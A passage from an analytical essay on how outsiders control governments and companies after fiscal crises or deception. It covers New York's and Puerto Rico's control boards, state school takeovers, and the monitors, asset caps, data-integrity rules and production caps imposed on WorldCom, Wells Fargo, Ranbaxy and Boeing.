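The board approved contracts individually, but only in categories it had chosen to review. The city sent it each of these contracts with a cost analysis and a certificate that the contract fitted the plan. The board could reject a contract only if it was inconsistent with the plan. If the board did not respond within 30 days, or 60 if it asked for more time, the contract went ahead, which kept ordinary business moving. The rule was stricter for borrowing, which had caused the crisis. The city could not borrow without the board's approval.

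The board's strongest power was custody of the money. From October 20, 1975, nearly all city revenue went into a fund the board controlled. The board authorised the city to make payments from the fund in line with the plan and could withdraw that authority if the city departed from it, so the board did not have to ask a court to stop an improper payment.

To keep false figures out of this process, the law let the board inspect and copy any of the city's books and required an annual audit by a nationally recognised accounting firm. It also barred city employees from giving the board false or misleading information, including estimates, and required them to tell the board promptly if they learned that earlier information was wrong. Anyone who knowingly broke these rules could be fired and convicted of a crime, so the penalty fell on the person responsible rather than on taxpayers.

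Within the total the board permitted, the mayor and council still chose what to spend the city's money on, and could favour police over libraries, for example. In terms of the five powers described earlier, the board could see, verify, approve and cap, but it replaced the city's decisions only when the city failed to produce an acceptable plan.

### Ending control and restarting it

The original control period could end only when three conditions held together:

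- No federal guarantee of the city's debt remained in force.
- Audited accounts showed no operating deficit in any of the previous three years. The accounts had to follow generally accepted accounting principles, which count a cost when the city incurs it, even if it pays later.
- The state and city comptrollers jointly certified that the city was meeting its borrowing needs in the public market and would probably continue to do so through the next financial year.

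The last condition relied on the judgement of lenders who were risking their own money. The law generally excluded sales to funds with city or state representatives on their governing bodies. This was a sensible precaution because the city had placed some of its debt with its own employees' pension funds before the crisis.

Once control had ended, the board had to restore it if any of five events occurred or was imminent:

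- The city missed a payment on its debt.
- It ran an operating deficit of more than $100 million.
- It issued short-term notes in breach of the legal limits.
- It broke the act in some other way that substantially impaired its ability to repay debt or balance its budget.
- The comptrollers could no longer certify that it had access to the public market.

The state made it hard for later politicians to weaken this arrangement. City bonds could include a state pledge not to substantially reduce the board's main powers, change the triggers, or remove the majority held by statewide elected officials and the governor's appointees. Bondholders could sue the state if it broke the pledge.

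Even so, a mandatory trigger still depends on people who are willing to apply it. In the financial year of the September 11 attacks, the city's operating deficit was about ten times the $100 million limit. The state and city comptrollers let the city count borrowed money as revenue, much as Wagner had done in 1965, and the board did not restore control. The leniency was understandable in the circumstances.

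The law also barred any control period from continuing beyond July 1, 2008, and the legislature did not extend the board's power to start a new one. The board would now have to ask the legislature to restore control. The deficit limit has never risen with the budget and is now less than 0.1 percent of annual spending, so a small forecasting error could exceed it.

### What the New York board achieved

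In 1976, the board rejected a contract between the Transit Authority and its main union. It then allowed raises only if higher productivity, lower fringe benefits or other approved savings covered their cost. The city balanced its budget under the new accounting rules in 1981, a year ahead of schedule. Control ended in 1986, when the city repaid the last of $1.65 billion in federally guaranteed bonds.

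The board probably deserves much of the credit for the city's budget discipline, but high inflation also helped by raising tax revenue, and the federal guarantees let the city borrow when few lenders would have trusted it. Mayor Ed Koch, who took office in 1978, publicly attacked the board as an affront to democratic government but privately credited it with helping him resist unions and other groups that wanted more money. Some of the board's value probably came from giving mayors someone else to blame.

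New York's recovery came partly from cuts that made public services worse. The City University ended free tuition in 1976, and in 1981, the year the budget balanced, the subway was close to its worst condition on record after years of neglected maintenance. The board did not cause all of this, since a bankrupt city would also have made cuts, but none of the conditions for ending its control measured subway service.

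One form of custody continued after the control period. Property tax payments go first into a fund for repaying debt, and the board must order the city to add money if the fund looks likely to fall short. The City of New York (2009) reported in a bond document that the fund had held the full amount at the start of every payment period since 1978. This simple rule about where money goes has worked for decades without anyone having to judge the city's forecasts.

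Monitoring alone has been less effective against poor budgeting. amNewYork's *City faces multibillion-dollar budget gaps* reports that in January 2026 the new city comptroller, Mark Levine, identified $3.8 billion of costs that the previous administration had left out of that year's budget. These costs included predictable expenses such as overtime and shelters for homeless people. The board had been reviewing the city's budgets throughout, but it could not reject them.

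In August, Levine (2026), in *Comptroller Levine Remarks to the Financial Control Board*, credited the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, with largely ending this practice and using reasonable revenue forecasts. But the city had relied on $6.1 billion of short-term and one-time measures, and Levine still expected a gap of $7.25 billion in the 2028 financial year. Mamdani, in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Attends the Annual New York State Financial Control Board Meeting* (2026), emphasised that the city had balanced its $125.8 billion budget without slashing services. Both accounts can be true, because temporary measures can balance one year's budget without closing the gaps in later years. Anyone can now find the weak points in the city's figures, which investors could not do in 1975.

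A smaller case shows that a state can end its control of a city too early. New York State also gave the nearly bankrupt city of Yonkers a control board in 1975. The New York State Archives' *Emergency Financial Control Board for the City of Yonkers* records that the state ended the board in 1978, when the city's finances were sound again. The state had to impose another board in 1984.

### Puerto Rico's board

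By 2016, Puerto Rico's government and public corporations had more than $70 billion in debt, and American bankruptcy law gave them no way to reduce it. Congress passed the Puerto Rico Oversight, Management, and Economic Stability Act (PROMESA), which created a control board for the island and a court process for cutting its debts. The board's budget powers resemble those of New York's board, but it has broader powers in other areas.

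| | New York City's board | Puerto Rico's board |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | The state legislature | The US Congress |
| Voting members | Four elected officials and three people appointed by the governor | Seven people appointed by the US president |
| Votes for the controlled government | Two | None |
| Power over new laws | No general power | Can act to stop laws that conflict with its fiscal plan |
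| Power over old debts | Could not force creditors to accept less | Can seek reductions through a federal court |
| Balanced years needed for exit | Three | Four |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempted Dismissals of Members of Puerto Rico’s Financial Oversight and Management Board* (2026), the president normally chooses six of the board's seven members from lists supplied by the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress, and picks the seventh freely. The president can also fill a seat without a list if the Senate confirms the choice. Puerto Rico's governor attends without a vote. Critics object that the board is undemocratic because the island's residents elect none of its voting members.

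The governor submits a multiyear fiscal plan, then an annual budget that must fit it. The board can demand changes to either and write its own version if the governor's revision still falls short. It also reviews contracts. When the legislature passes a law, the governor must send it to the board with a cost estimate and a certificate stating whether it fits the plan. Budget control alone would not stop a legislature from approving a balanced budget in June and passing an expensive pension law in July.

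The board's largest achievement is restructuring the central government's debt, which took effect in March 2022 and reduced about $33 billion of claims to about $7.4 billion. New York's board could only make the city live within its means while it repaid what it owed. But a board that restructures debt has to decide who loses money, which gives creditors a strong interest in who sits on it.

The last major case is over the debt of the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority, which a group of bondholders puts at about $12 billion. The board estimated that its recent offers would give creditors $2.6 billion. A federal appeals court largely accepted the creditors' claims in November 2024, and the parties have not settled.

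On August 1, 2025, President Trump sent dismissal notices to five of the board's seven members. A sixth received one after calling the dismissals a setback for the island. PROMESA allows removal only for cause, and the notices gave none. The White House later accused the members of inefficiency and neglect, and unnamed officials endorsed criticism of the board's efforts to cut the power company's debts. Three of the members sued, and in September 2026 a federal judge permanently blocked their removal, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *Federal Judge Permanently Blocks Trump’s Unlawful Federal Oversight and Management Board Firings* (2026).

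Four members remain on Puerto Rico's oversight board, according to The Bond Buyer's *Trump still looking to remove Puerto Rico oversight board members*. Some analysts expect a very different approach if Trump can fill six or seven seats, since the one member he had previously appointed was the most favourable to bondholders. The board's bylaws still let four members make most decisions by majority vote. But PROMESA requires five votes to put another public body into the main restructuring process, so the board cannot currently do this.

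To end its control, the board must find that Puerto Rico can borrow at reasonable rates and has balanced its budget for four years in a row. The island's government has often published its audited accounts years late, which makes the second condition hard to verify. A government can therefore prolong outside control just by failing to produce its accounts on time.

### Washington's finance officer

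Congress gave Washington, DC, a board in 1995, when the city was close to insolvency. The same law created an independent chief financial officer. The board suspended its work in 2001, after four balanced budgets in a row, but the officer's post remained. The officer prepares the official revenue estimate, and the mayor and council must fit their budget within it. The officer also estimates the cost of proposed laws before the council adopts them. The mayor appoints the officer for five years with the council's approval, and can dismiss the officer only for cause. The post is arguably the most useful thing that any of the three boards left behind. It prevents the simplest trick that New York used in the 1970s, while elected officials still decide how to spend the money. It also protects the city permanently against bad forecasts, whereas a control board usually arrives only after bad forecasts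 have done their damage.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

City budgets often improve under control boards, but the boards may not be the reason. States impose boards on places already in trouble, and these places differ from others in ways that affect their later budgets. Researchers call this the selection problem.

Suppose a state takes over the ten cities with the largest deficits. On average, they spend 12 percent more than they collect. Seven points of this come from lasting problems and five from bad luck that year, such as a lost lawsuit. If the bad luck does not recur, the average deficit will fall to 7 percent the next year even if the boards do nothing. Anyone who compared the two years would credit the boards with a five-point improvement.

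Comparing these cities with healthy ones can instead make boards look less effective than they are. A city that has lost its main employer may keep declining under an excellent board, while a prosperous city does well without one. Boards also tend to come with loans, state aid or debt relief, as in New York, so even a fair comparison may measure the combined effect of the board and the financial help.

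Gao, Lee and Murphy (2019), in *Municipal Borrowing Costs and State Policies for Distressed Municipalities*, avoided part of this problem by comparing state policies. Some American states have programmes to intervene in local governments in financial trouble, while others let them file for bankruptcy without first meeting state conditions. Either policy affects lenders' expectations about every local government in the state, including healthy ones, so the researchers did not have to rely on the few that had come under outside control.

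Researchers found that local governments paid less to borrow in states with intervention programmes, and that their costs rose less in bad economic times. When a local government defaulted in a state with unconditional access to bankruptcy, borrowing costs also rose for other local governments there. The programmes seem to have contained this spread. An interest rate difference of just a tenth of a percentage point on $1 billion of debt adds up to $1 million a year.

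This is reasonable evidence that lenders value a credible promise of state intervention. It is weaker evidence for control boards in particular, because the programmes can also include financial help and technical advice. States also did not adopt their policies at random. And lenders may charge less because they expect the state to protect them at residents' expense, in which case cheaper borrowing would partly reflect a transfer of risk to taxpayers.

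### State takeovers of schools

School districts provide better evidence about services, because most American pupils take standardised tests every year. States have taken over struggling districts since the late 1980s, typically by replacing the elected school board or transferring its powers to a state appointee. *Evaluating Education Governance* (Schueler and Bleiberg, 2022) studied 35 districts that states took over between 2011 and 2016. It compared the change in test scores from before to after each takeover with the change over the same years in districts that had not been taken over. If scores in the two groups were moving in parallel before the takeovers, a later divergence is more likely to be an effect of the takeover.

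They found no evidence that takeovers raised achievement on average. English scores appear to have fallen in the early years, and the longer-term effects were less clear. Results varied a good deal between districts. Takeovers seem to have been less harmful where most pupils were Latino, and least effective where achievement was already higher.

Schueler and Bleiberg also found that poor academic performance did little to predict which districts a state would take over, after controlling for other characteristics. This affects how to interpret the averages, because there is less reason to expect better teaching if a state takes over a district for its finances or politics.

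Some takeovers have done much better than the average. Massachusetts took over the schools of Lawrence, a poor former mill city, in 2011. Schueler, Goodman and Deming (2017), in *Can States Take Over and Turn Around School Districts?*, found large gains in mathematics and modest gains in reading during the first two years. The state's appointee replaced many head teachers, gave schools more freedom, and ran intensive tutoring during holidays. Putting new people in charge of a budget does not automatically produce a school improvement programme like this one.

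The financial results of takeovers look different from the academic ones. *How State Takeovers of School Districts Affect Education Finance, 1990 to 2019* (Lyon, Bleiberg and Schueler, 2024) found that takeovers raised annual spending by roughly $2,000 per pupil after five years and improved districts' financial condition. Most of the extra money came from the states, and much of it went towards costs districts had built up in the past. Districts where most pupils were Black, which states took over disproportionately often, had no such increase in spending.

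### Balanced budgets and working services

A board can balance a budget by postponing repairs, so its financial results can look better than its practical ones. The saving appears in this year's accounts, while the damage may take years to show. New York's law partly allowed for this by letting the city ask for a change to its plan if unforeseen events meant that a balanced budget would seriously harm essential services. But the city had to prove its case to the board, and the slow decay that follows postponed repairs is not unforeseen.

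A board may also be able to refuse a bad contract but unable to provide a good service. In Puerto Rico, the board and successive governments agreed that a private company should run the electricity grid, and LUMA Energy took over the wires in June 2021. In November 2026, the island's Supreme Court voided the extension of LUMA's contract. The Los Angeles Times' *Puerto Rico’s Supreme Court cancels a key power contract* (2026) describes persistent power cuts and unfinished repairs from a 2017 hurricane.

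The power cuts show that ten years of the board's control over budgets and contracts did not give the island a reliable supply. They are poor evidence that the board made matters worse, because it inherited a utility that managers had neglected for decades. The Rio Times' *Puerto Rico Moves to Replace Grid Operator* (2026) reports that the board will have a say over LUMA's successor through its power to review contracts, but the board cannot make a capable company bid.

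The starkest case is Flint, Michigan, where state-appointed emergency managers held the powers of the mayor and council. In April 2014, the city began taking its water from the Flint River to save money. It did not treat the water to stop the pipes from corroding, and lead entered the supply. A year later, the governor declared the financial emergency over while residents were still drinking the water. The city would not have passed a test that included independent samples from household taps.

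## How are companies controlled after false accounts or false safety data?

After a company deceives people, regulators and courts often restrict something it badly needs, such as its cash, its growth or its right to sell new products. They rarely impose anything as broad as a control board. Restrictions give managers a reason to act quickly, and regulators and courts don't have to run the business. How well this works depends on the restriction and on what the company must prove to have it lifted.

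### WorldCom's monitor

WorldCom, an American telephone company with more than 20 million customers, admitted in June 2002 that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. Later estimates were about $11 billion. Much of the fraud consisted of recording running costs as investments. For example, if a company pays another network $100 to carry its calls, it should subtract the whole $100 from that year's profit. If it instead records the $100 as equipment that will last ten years, it subtracts only $10 that year and overstates its profit by $90.

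*Restoring Trust* (Breeden, 2003) found that accountants at WorldCom's headquarters could create or erase figures just by saying that the finance director or the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, wanted it. Accountants elsewhere generally could not see the changes. Fewer than 100 of more than 55,000 employees seem to have taken part in the fraud. The board had lent Ebbers more than $400 million and let him hand out $238 million in payments to favoured staff.

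The SEC sued the day after the admission, long before it finished investigating. Two days later, with WorldCom's agreement, federal judge Jed Rakoff ordered the company to preserve its records and accept a corporate monitor. According to the SEC's *Court Orders WorldCom to Preserve Documents and Assets, Will Appoint Corporate Monitor* (2002), the monitor would oversee all compensation, to stop people from profiting from the fraud and draining the company's assets. Until the monitor arrived, WorldCom could not pay any current or former director, officer or employee more than $100,000. Starting with limits on pay was sensible because managers who expect to be dismissed may try to take money with them.

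Judge Rakoff chose Richard Breeden, a former chairman of the SEC, from a list that the SEC and WorldCom had agreed on. CBS News reported that Rakoff wanted somebody who would look into "every nook and cranny". Breeden's job soon grew, and Katzenbach (2003), a new WorldCom director, described it to the Senate in *Testimony of Mr. Nicholas Katzenbach*. He said that Breeden reviewed and approved pay and spending, had almost unlimited access to information, and was invited to every board meeting. Rakoff (2003), in *SEC v. WorldCom, Inc*, credited Breeden with saving the company tens of millions of dollars.

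WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, so its creditors and a second court were also watching its spending. This makes it hard to say how much of the recovery was due to Breeden. The company replaced its whole board, hired a new chief executive and more than 400 finance staff, and closed the accounting department where most of the fraud took place. Breeden advised on these changes but did not have to impose them, because the new managers wanted them as well. A monitor's work would have been much harder if Ebbers had still been in charge.

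In November 2002, Rakoff issued a permanent injunction that dealt more directly with WorldCom's reports. According to the SEC (2002), the company had to hire a consultant acceptable to the SEC to review its accounting controls, including those over the costs it had misrecorded. Breeden would settle any disagreement about the review plan. Accounting staff and senior managers had to take yearly training for at least three years.

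The injunction also required Breeden to review how the company was governed. At first, the board only had to report what it had done about each of his recommendations. By July 2003, before he had finished writing them, the company had promised to adopt every recommendation unless the court excused it from one.

### The rules Breeden left behind

Breeden made 78 recommendations in August 2003. Every director except the chief executive had to be independent, and no director or outside auditor could serve for more than ten years. The board had to set a cap on yearly pay, initially no higher than $15 million, and only a shareholder vote could allow anyone to be paid more. The company could not grant stock options for at least five years. Options had rewarded executives for a high share price, and false profits had helped keep the price high.

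Breeden put most of these rules in the company's articles of incorporation, which he called its governance constitution. A board can often change bylaws without the shareholders' consent, but it can't change the articles that way. Even a future chief executive who dominated the board, as Ebbers had, would need the shareholders' votes to remove the limits. New York's pledge protected its control board from later politicians in the same way.

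*"Restoring Trust" or Losing Perspective?* (2003), a memorandum from the prominent corporate law firm Wachtell Lipton, attacked Breeden for apparently offering his rules as a blueprint for all public companies. The objection is reasonable for honest companies, because a ten-year limit on directors would make them lose experienced people, and most of them have no chief executive like Ebbers to guard against. It is much weaker against the rules for WorldCom.

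The SEC also obtained a penalty of $750 million, payable to the fraud's victims in cash and shares. Rakoff noted that it was 75 times larger than any earlier penalty of its kind. But he cited estimates that the company had gained between $10 billion and $17 billion from the fraud, so the penalty was far too small on its own to deter a similar fraud. A penalty that matched the gain would have destroyed the company and put 50,000 mostly innocent people out of work. Rakoff thought the best punishment was to prosecute the people responsible, and Ebbers later received a 25-year prison sentence.

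Rakoff set no date or numerical test for ending the court's supervision. He kept authority over the case for as long as it took to secure the new controls. The company, renamed MCI, left bankruptcy in April 2004. In MCI's 2004 annual report to investors, *Form 10-K*, management said its financial controls had significantly improved but disclosed a serious weakness in how it accounted for income tax. According to Tech Monitor, MCI later corrected its accounts for three quarters of 2005. These corrections are not evidence of fraud, and MCI's supervisors wanted it to report its own errors.

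Verizon bought MCI in January 2006 (Channel Futures, *Verizon Closes MCI Acquisition*, 2006), less than three years after urging the court to liquidate it. Once Verizon was the only shareholder, rules that depended on shareholder votes meant little. MCI had been independent for less than two years, so nobody learned whether Breeden's constitution could restrain a powerful chief executive during a boom.

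### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, set sales targets that many of its branch staff could not meet honestly. Employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for, as many as 3.5 million by the bank's own estimate. The bank had also told investors that its success in selling several products to each customer was a strength, so the false accounts inflated a figure that investors relied on.

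Wells Fargo had already paid fines when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, capped the bank's size on February 2, 2018. Janet Yellen, who then led the Federal Reserve, said the bank would not expand until it could do so safely, in a statement quoted in Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025). The order limited total assets to their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The Federal Reserve measured assets as an average over two quarters to allow for ordinary fluctuations. The bank also had to replace three directors, according to Independent Banker's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

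Wells Fargo could still make any individual loan without asking permission. But each deposit a bank accepts adds to its assets, even if the bank just holds the money as cash. Near its asset limit, Wells Fargo had to turn away some large deposits or give up other business to make room for them.

The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's total assets did not itself prevent the bank from opening false accounts. An account with no money in it adds nothing to total assets, so the bank could have opened millions more without reaching the limit. The Federal Reserve was relying instead on the bank's desire to grow. It also trusted the figure it capped, because nobody had accused Wells Fargo of misstating its total assets. A cap on the number of customer accounts would have been closer to the offence, but the bank's count of accounts had just proved unreliable.

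### What it took to lift the cap

The bank had to submit plans for a more effective board and for better control of its compliance and operational risks. Once the Federal Reserve accepted the plans, the bank had to carry them out and have outsiders review the work. The outside review was originally due by September 30, 2018, but the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 3, 2025.

The Federal Reserve (2025) said the bank had met all the conditions for removing the cap. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that the Federal Reserve had examined the bank's repairs and the outside assessments, and had also made its own assessment. This extra step protects against a lenient reviewer, because an outsider hired by the bank could not end the cap just by approving the bank's work.

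The rest of the order stayed in force for another nine months, until the Federal Reserve terminated it on March 5, 2026. To end it, the bank had to complete a second outside review and show that its improvements had made the risk programme effective (Federal Reserve, 2026). Ending control in stages was a good approach because the regulator could still watch how the bank used its regained freedom to grow.

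The cap was expensive for Wells Fargo, whose assets fell slightly between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, while those of its rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4.0 trillion. The cap also hurt some customers. In April 2020, the Federal Reserve relaxed it so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic, but required the bank to give up the profits from those loans. A growth cap probably needs a similar exception for emergencies.

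The cap's effect on the bank's conduct is less clear. In December 2022, the federal consumer finance regulator fined Wells Fargo $1.7 billion and ordered it to pay customers more than $2 billion over mishandled loans and accounts. In June 2025, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee listed other penalties and accusations in a letter to the Federal Reserve. Some of these cases concerned conduct from before the cap, and closer supervision tends to uncover more faults. Still, a bank can break consumer law for years while staying within a limit on its assets.

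A fine probably could not have kept the attention of Wells Fargo's managers for seven years, because a bank pays a fine only once. The asset cap grew more costly every year that the bank's rivals expanded.

### Ranbaxy and the burden of proof

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, rarely repeats a drug maker's tests. It reads the results the company submits and inspects some of the places that produced them. In the late 1980s, investigators found that makers of generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines, had submitted false data and bribed FDA staff. The FDA responded in 1991 with its Application Integrity Policy.

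In February 2009, the FDA applied the policy to a plant that the generic drug maker Ranbaxy owned at Paonta Sahib in northern India. A former employee had warned the agency about the company's data several years earlier. *Ranbaxy’s Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility* (Karst, 2009) quotes the FDA's letter, in which the agency said Ranbaxy had submitted untrue statements of material fact in its applications. Many of the false data concerned stability tests, which show how long a medicine remains fit to use. A company might have to test samples after three, six and nine months of storage. Ranbaxy had run some tests on the same day, or within days of each other, and reported that they were months apart.

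Under the policy, the FDA stops all substantive scientific review of new and pending applications that contain data from the plant, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA Takes New Regulatory Action Against Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib Plant in India* reported. The company has to propose a correction plan that includes an independent audit of the affected applications. An FDA official, quoted in FDAnews' *Ranbaxy Compliance Issues Lead FDA to Halt Application Reviews*, said Ranbaxy could either withdraw an application or have its data assessed for validity.

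A drug maker must always prove that its medicine meets the legal standard, but the FDA normally assumes that the company's test results are genuine. The FDA's Application Integrity Policy removes that assumption for a company found to have submitted fabricated data. If inspectors prove that five of the 200 test results in an application were fabricated, the FDA can set all 200 aside until the company shows that the other 195 are genuine. Without the policy, the company could withdraw the five and defend the rest, and the FDA would have to find any other fabricated results one at a time.

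The change also gives the company a reason to avoid delay. When a regulator has to prove each falsehood, a company gains by losing files and disputing every finding, because it can keep selling in the meantime. If the company has to prove that its data are true, delay postpones its sales. An honest company can usually produce the original laboratory records fairly cheaply, while a dishonest one has none. The rule is hard on a company that did the tests properly but kept poor records, and patients may wait longer for a cheaper medicine.

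### What the suspension did not reach

The suspension covered only applications with data from Paonta Sahib, though the FDA had separately barred imports of finished drugs and active ingredients from three Ranbaxy units in September 2008. Ranbaxy could still win approvals based on work done elsewhere. In November 2011, the FDA approved Ranbaxy's generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, one of the best-selling medicines in history, for production in New Jersey.

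In January 2012, a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, placed further controls on Ranbaxy. The company had to hire an outside expert to review the affected plants and audit the applications that relied on their data. It also had to withdraw any application that contained false data, set up its own office of data reliability, and pay for future outside audits of the plants. It could not make drugs for the American market at the named plants until the plants met the required standards. Ranbaxy also gave up any claim to be the only generic seller of three drugs for 180 days, which can be the most profitable period in a generic drug's life.

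The outside auditors checked whether data were genuine, a much narrower question than whether a company has a good compliance culture. An auditor can compare a reported test date with the laboratory's log and the machine's record. Someone else can then repeat the comparison, as the colleges repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat.

According to the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to criminal charges in May 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million. That September, the FDA sent it a letter about violations of the decree and barred it from making drugs for the American market at another plant, in Mohali, where the agency's own inspectors had found faults in late 2012. In January 2014, the FDA extended the ban to a fourth Indian site, Toansa, where staff had retested failed samples until they got an acceptable result. Sun Pharma, a larger Indian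 company, took over Ranbaxy in 2015.

The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* still included Paonta Sahib in August 2026, more than 17 years after the suspension began. The policy has no time limit, so a company cannot wait for it to expire. The policy kept the FDA from relying on the plant's bad data, but it did not reform Ranbaxy. If false reporting is habitual across a company, controlling one site does not stop it at the others.

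### Boeing's agreement without a monitor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The Justice Department accused Boeing of conspiring to defraud its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Two of Boeing's technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decides what training pilots need, and the pilots' manuals left the system out. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two who stood trial.

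In January 2021, the Justice Department agreed to defer the prosecution for three years and drop the charge if Boeing kept its promises. Boeing paid a fine of $243.6 million, as well as much larger sums to airlines and the victims' families. It also had to improve its compliance programme and report on its own progress, but the Justice Department did not require an independent monitor. The department reasoned that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not helped with it, and that Boeing had already made improvements.

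This was a strange arrangement for a company accused of deceiving a regulator, because prosecutors would rely mainly on Boeing's reports to check their view that only a few employees had lied. If that view was correct, a monitor might have been a waste of money.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place, and Boeing could not find a record of the work. In May 2024, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disputed that conclusion.

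That July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a further fine and accept an independent monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, largely because of how the monitor would be chosen. The next deal was more lenient, even though the victims' families had opposed the rejected one as too lenient.

In May 2025, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing, which would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality. The fine was officially $487.2 million, but Boeing got credit for the $243.6 million it had already paid (American Machinist, *Boeing Avoids Prosecution, Will Pay Over $1B*, 2025). Instead of having a monitor, Boeing would hire a compliance consultant for two years (Radical Compliance, *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing*), whom it could choose itself (Fortune,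 2025). The consultant would recommend improvements and report directly to the government (Claims Journal, 2025).

O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. According to FlightGlobal, he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal did not secure the accountability needed for public safety, but found he had no legal basis to refuse. The families asked a federal appeals court to intervene, and the court scheduled arguments for February 5, 2026, according to the Department of Justice.

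The threat of prosecution is a weak form of control if the government does not want to go to trial. In Boeing's case, prosecutors made a deal, declared a breach and then made a weaker deal, which the judge thought inadequate but could not improve. By contrast, the judge in WorldCom's case could approve, extend and enforce the monitor's work.

### The cap on 737 MAX production

The FAA also took a much simpler measure in January 2024, when it limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month. The cap addressed a likely cause of the faults, since workers under pressure to finish aircraft quickly are more likely to skip steps and records. Aircraft are also easy to count, so Boeing could hardly have hidden a breach.

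Boeing had to show that its factories were under control before it could increase production. It agreed with the FAA on six measures of production quality, including how much work it was finishing out of sequence. The FAA put more inspectors in the factories, so it did not have to rely on Boeing's figures alone.

For more than a year, the cap had little direct effect on output, because Boeing's own quality problems and a long strike kept production below 38 a month until about the middle of 2025. Such a limit costs a company money only when the company could otherwise exceed it. The early cap still had some value, because managers knew they could not make up for lost time by rushing.

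The FAA raised the limit on Boeing's 737 Max production to 42 a month in October 2025. In May 2026, after what both call a capstone review, it approved an increase to 47. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reported that before the approval, Boeing tested its production system at that rate and FAA inspectors reviewed the production lines extensively. Boeing had good reason to want higher limits. It had more than 6,200 aircraft on order, and The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* described faster production as crucial for paying down its debt.

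Boeing has not rushed to use the new limit. In July 2026, the head of its airliner business told reporters that Boeing would build 52 aircraft a month only after production was stable at 47, according to Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026). In September, Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that slow wing production was delaying this. By October, Boeing was aiming for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

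Raising a cap in steps lets a regulator check how the company performs at each level before allowing the next. The Federal Reserve gave up that option at Wells Fargo by removing the cap all at once. If defects increase when Boeing builds 47 aircraft a month, the FAA can refuse to allow 52 without having to justify a new punishment. But the regulator needs enough inspectors to judge every step, and the FAA had relied too heavily on Boeing before the crashes.

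### Do monitors prevent repeat offences?

Most corporate monitors have less power than Breeden had. *The Corporate Monitor* (Khanna and Dickinson, 2007) traces modern monitors to a 1994 settlement with Prudential Securities, an investment firm. A company agrees to a monitor to avoid prosecution and pays for the monitor's work. Some monitors influence many of a company's decisions, while others are closer to advisers. The Daily Journal described one who interviewed everyone from the chairman to junior sales staff and toured plants on several continents with up to four accountants and lawyers, looking for signs that attitudes had changed.

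The best available study, *Out of Site Out of Mind* by Lindsey Gallo, Kendall Lynch and Rimmy Tomy, examined companies that had settled with prosecutors. According to Chicago Booth Review, it found that monitors can meaningfully reduce violations while they are at a company, but the effect fades after they leave.

This could mean that companies behave better only while somebody is watching, or that the monitors started real improvements that needed more time to take hold. Either explanation is a reason to end a monitor's term when the company passes a test rather than on a fixed date. Both also suggest that some checking should continue afterwards, as it did at Wells Fargo for nine months after the cap ended.

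Even good studies can mismeasure a monitor's effect, because researchers can count only detected violations. Suppose a company commits 100 violations a year and regulators detect 20. If a monitor reduces violations to 60 but helps regulators detect half of them, the official count rises to 30 even though the company's conduct has improved. When the monitor leaves, violations may return to 100 and the count to 20, which would look like an improvement.

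Gallo and her colleagues found the opposite pattern, so better detection by monitors cannot explain their result. But regulators may inspect a company less while a monitor is there and resume normal inspections when the monitor leaves. That would produce the same pattern even if the company's conduct never changed.

Selection distorts comparisons of companies with and without monitors, as it does comparisons of control boards. Prosecutors tend to require monitors at companies whose compliance programmes look weak and to excuse companies that have already improved theirs. Nobody has tested monitors in a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat.

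The underlying data are also poor. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a study in the Texas Law Review, notes that the American government does not measure rates of corporate crime as it does for most other crimes, so the study had to use three indirect measures. *Crime and Punishment*, a study from Columbia Business School, also notes that there is little empirical evidence on the enforcement of corporate law. Monitors' reports are usually secret, so outsiders cannot compare what different monitors did.

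Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* argues that settlements without prosecution do not prevent repeat offences, and cites large multinationals that have received several. Such companies do exist, and Boeing may be one, since Ford and Hess (2009) listed it among companies that had already had a monitor, well before the 737 MAX crashes. But larger companies have more opportunities to break the law, so we would expect them to be overrepresented among companies with several settlements. Many settlements also involve no monitor, so their failures are weak evidence about whether monitors work.

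Monitors probably reduce misconduct while they are present, but there is little evidence that they change a company permanently. The evidence for growth caps and suspended applications is even less systematic and comes mainly from a few prominent cases. Their advantage is that they keep hurting the company's business until it meets the conditions, whereas a company under a monitor with a fixed term may only have to wait for the term to end.

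| Lever | Main example | What the company loses | What the outsider must verify | How control ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending approval | WorldCom | Freedom to pay people and spend money without consent | Where the money is going and why | A court is satisfied with the new controls | Needs constant attention and cooperative managers |
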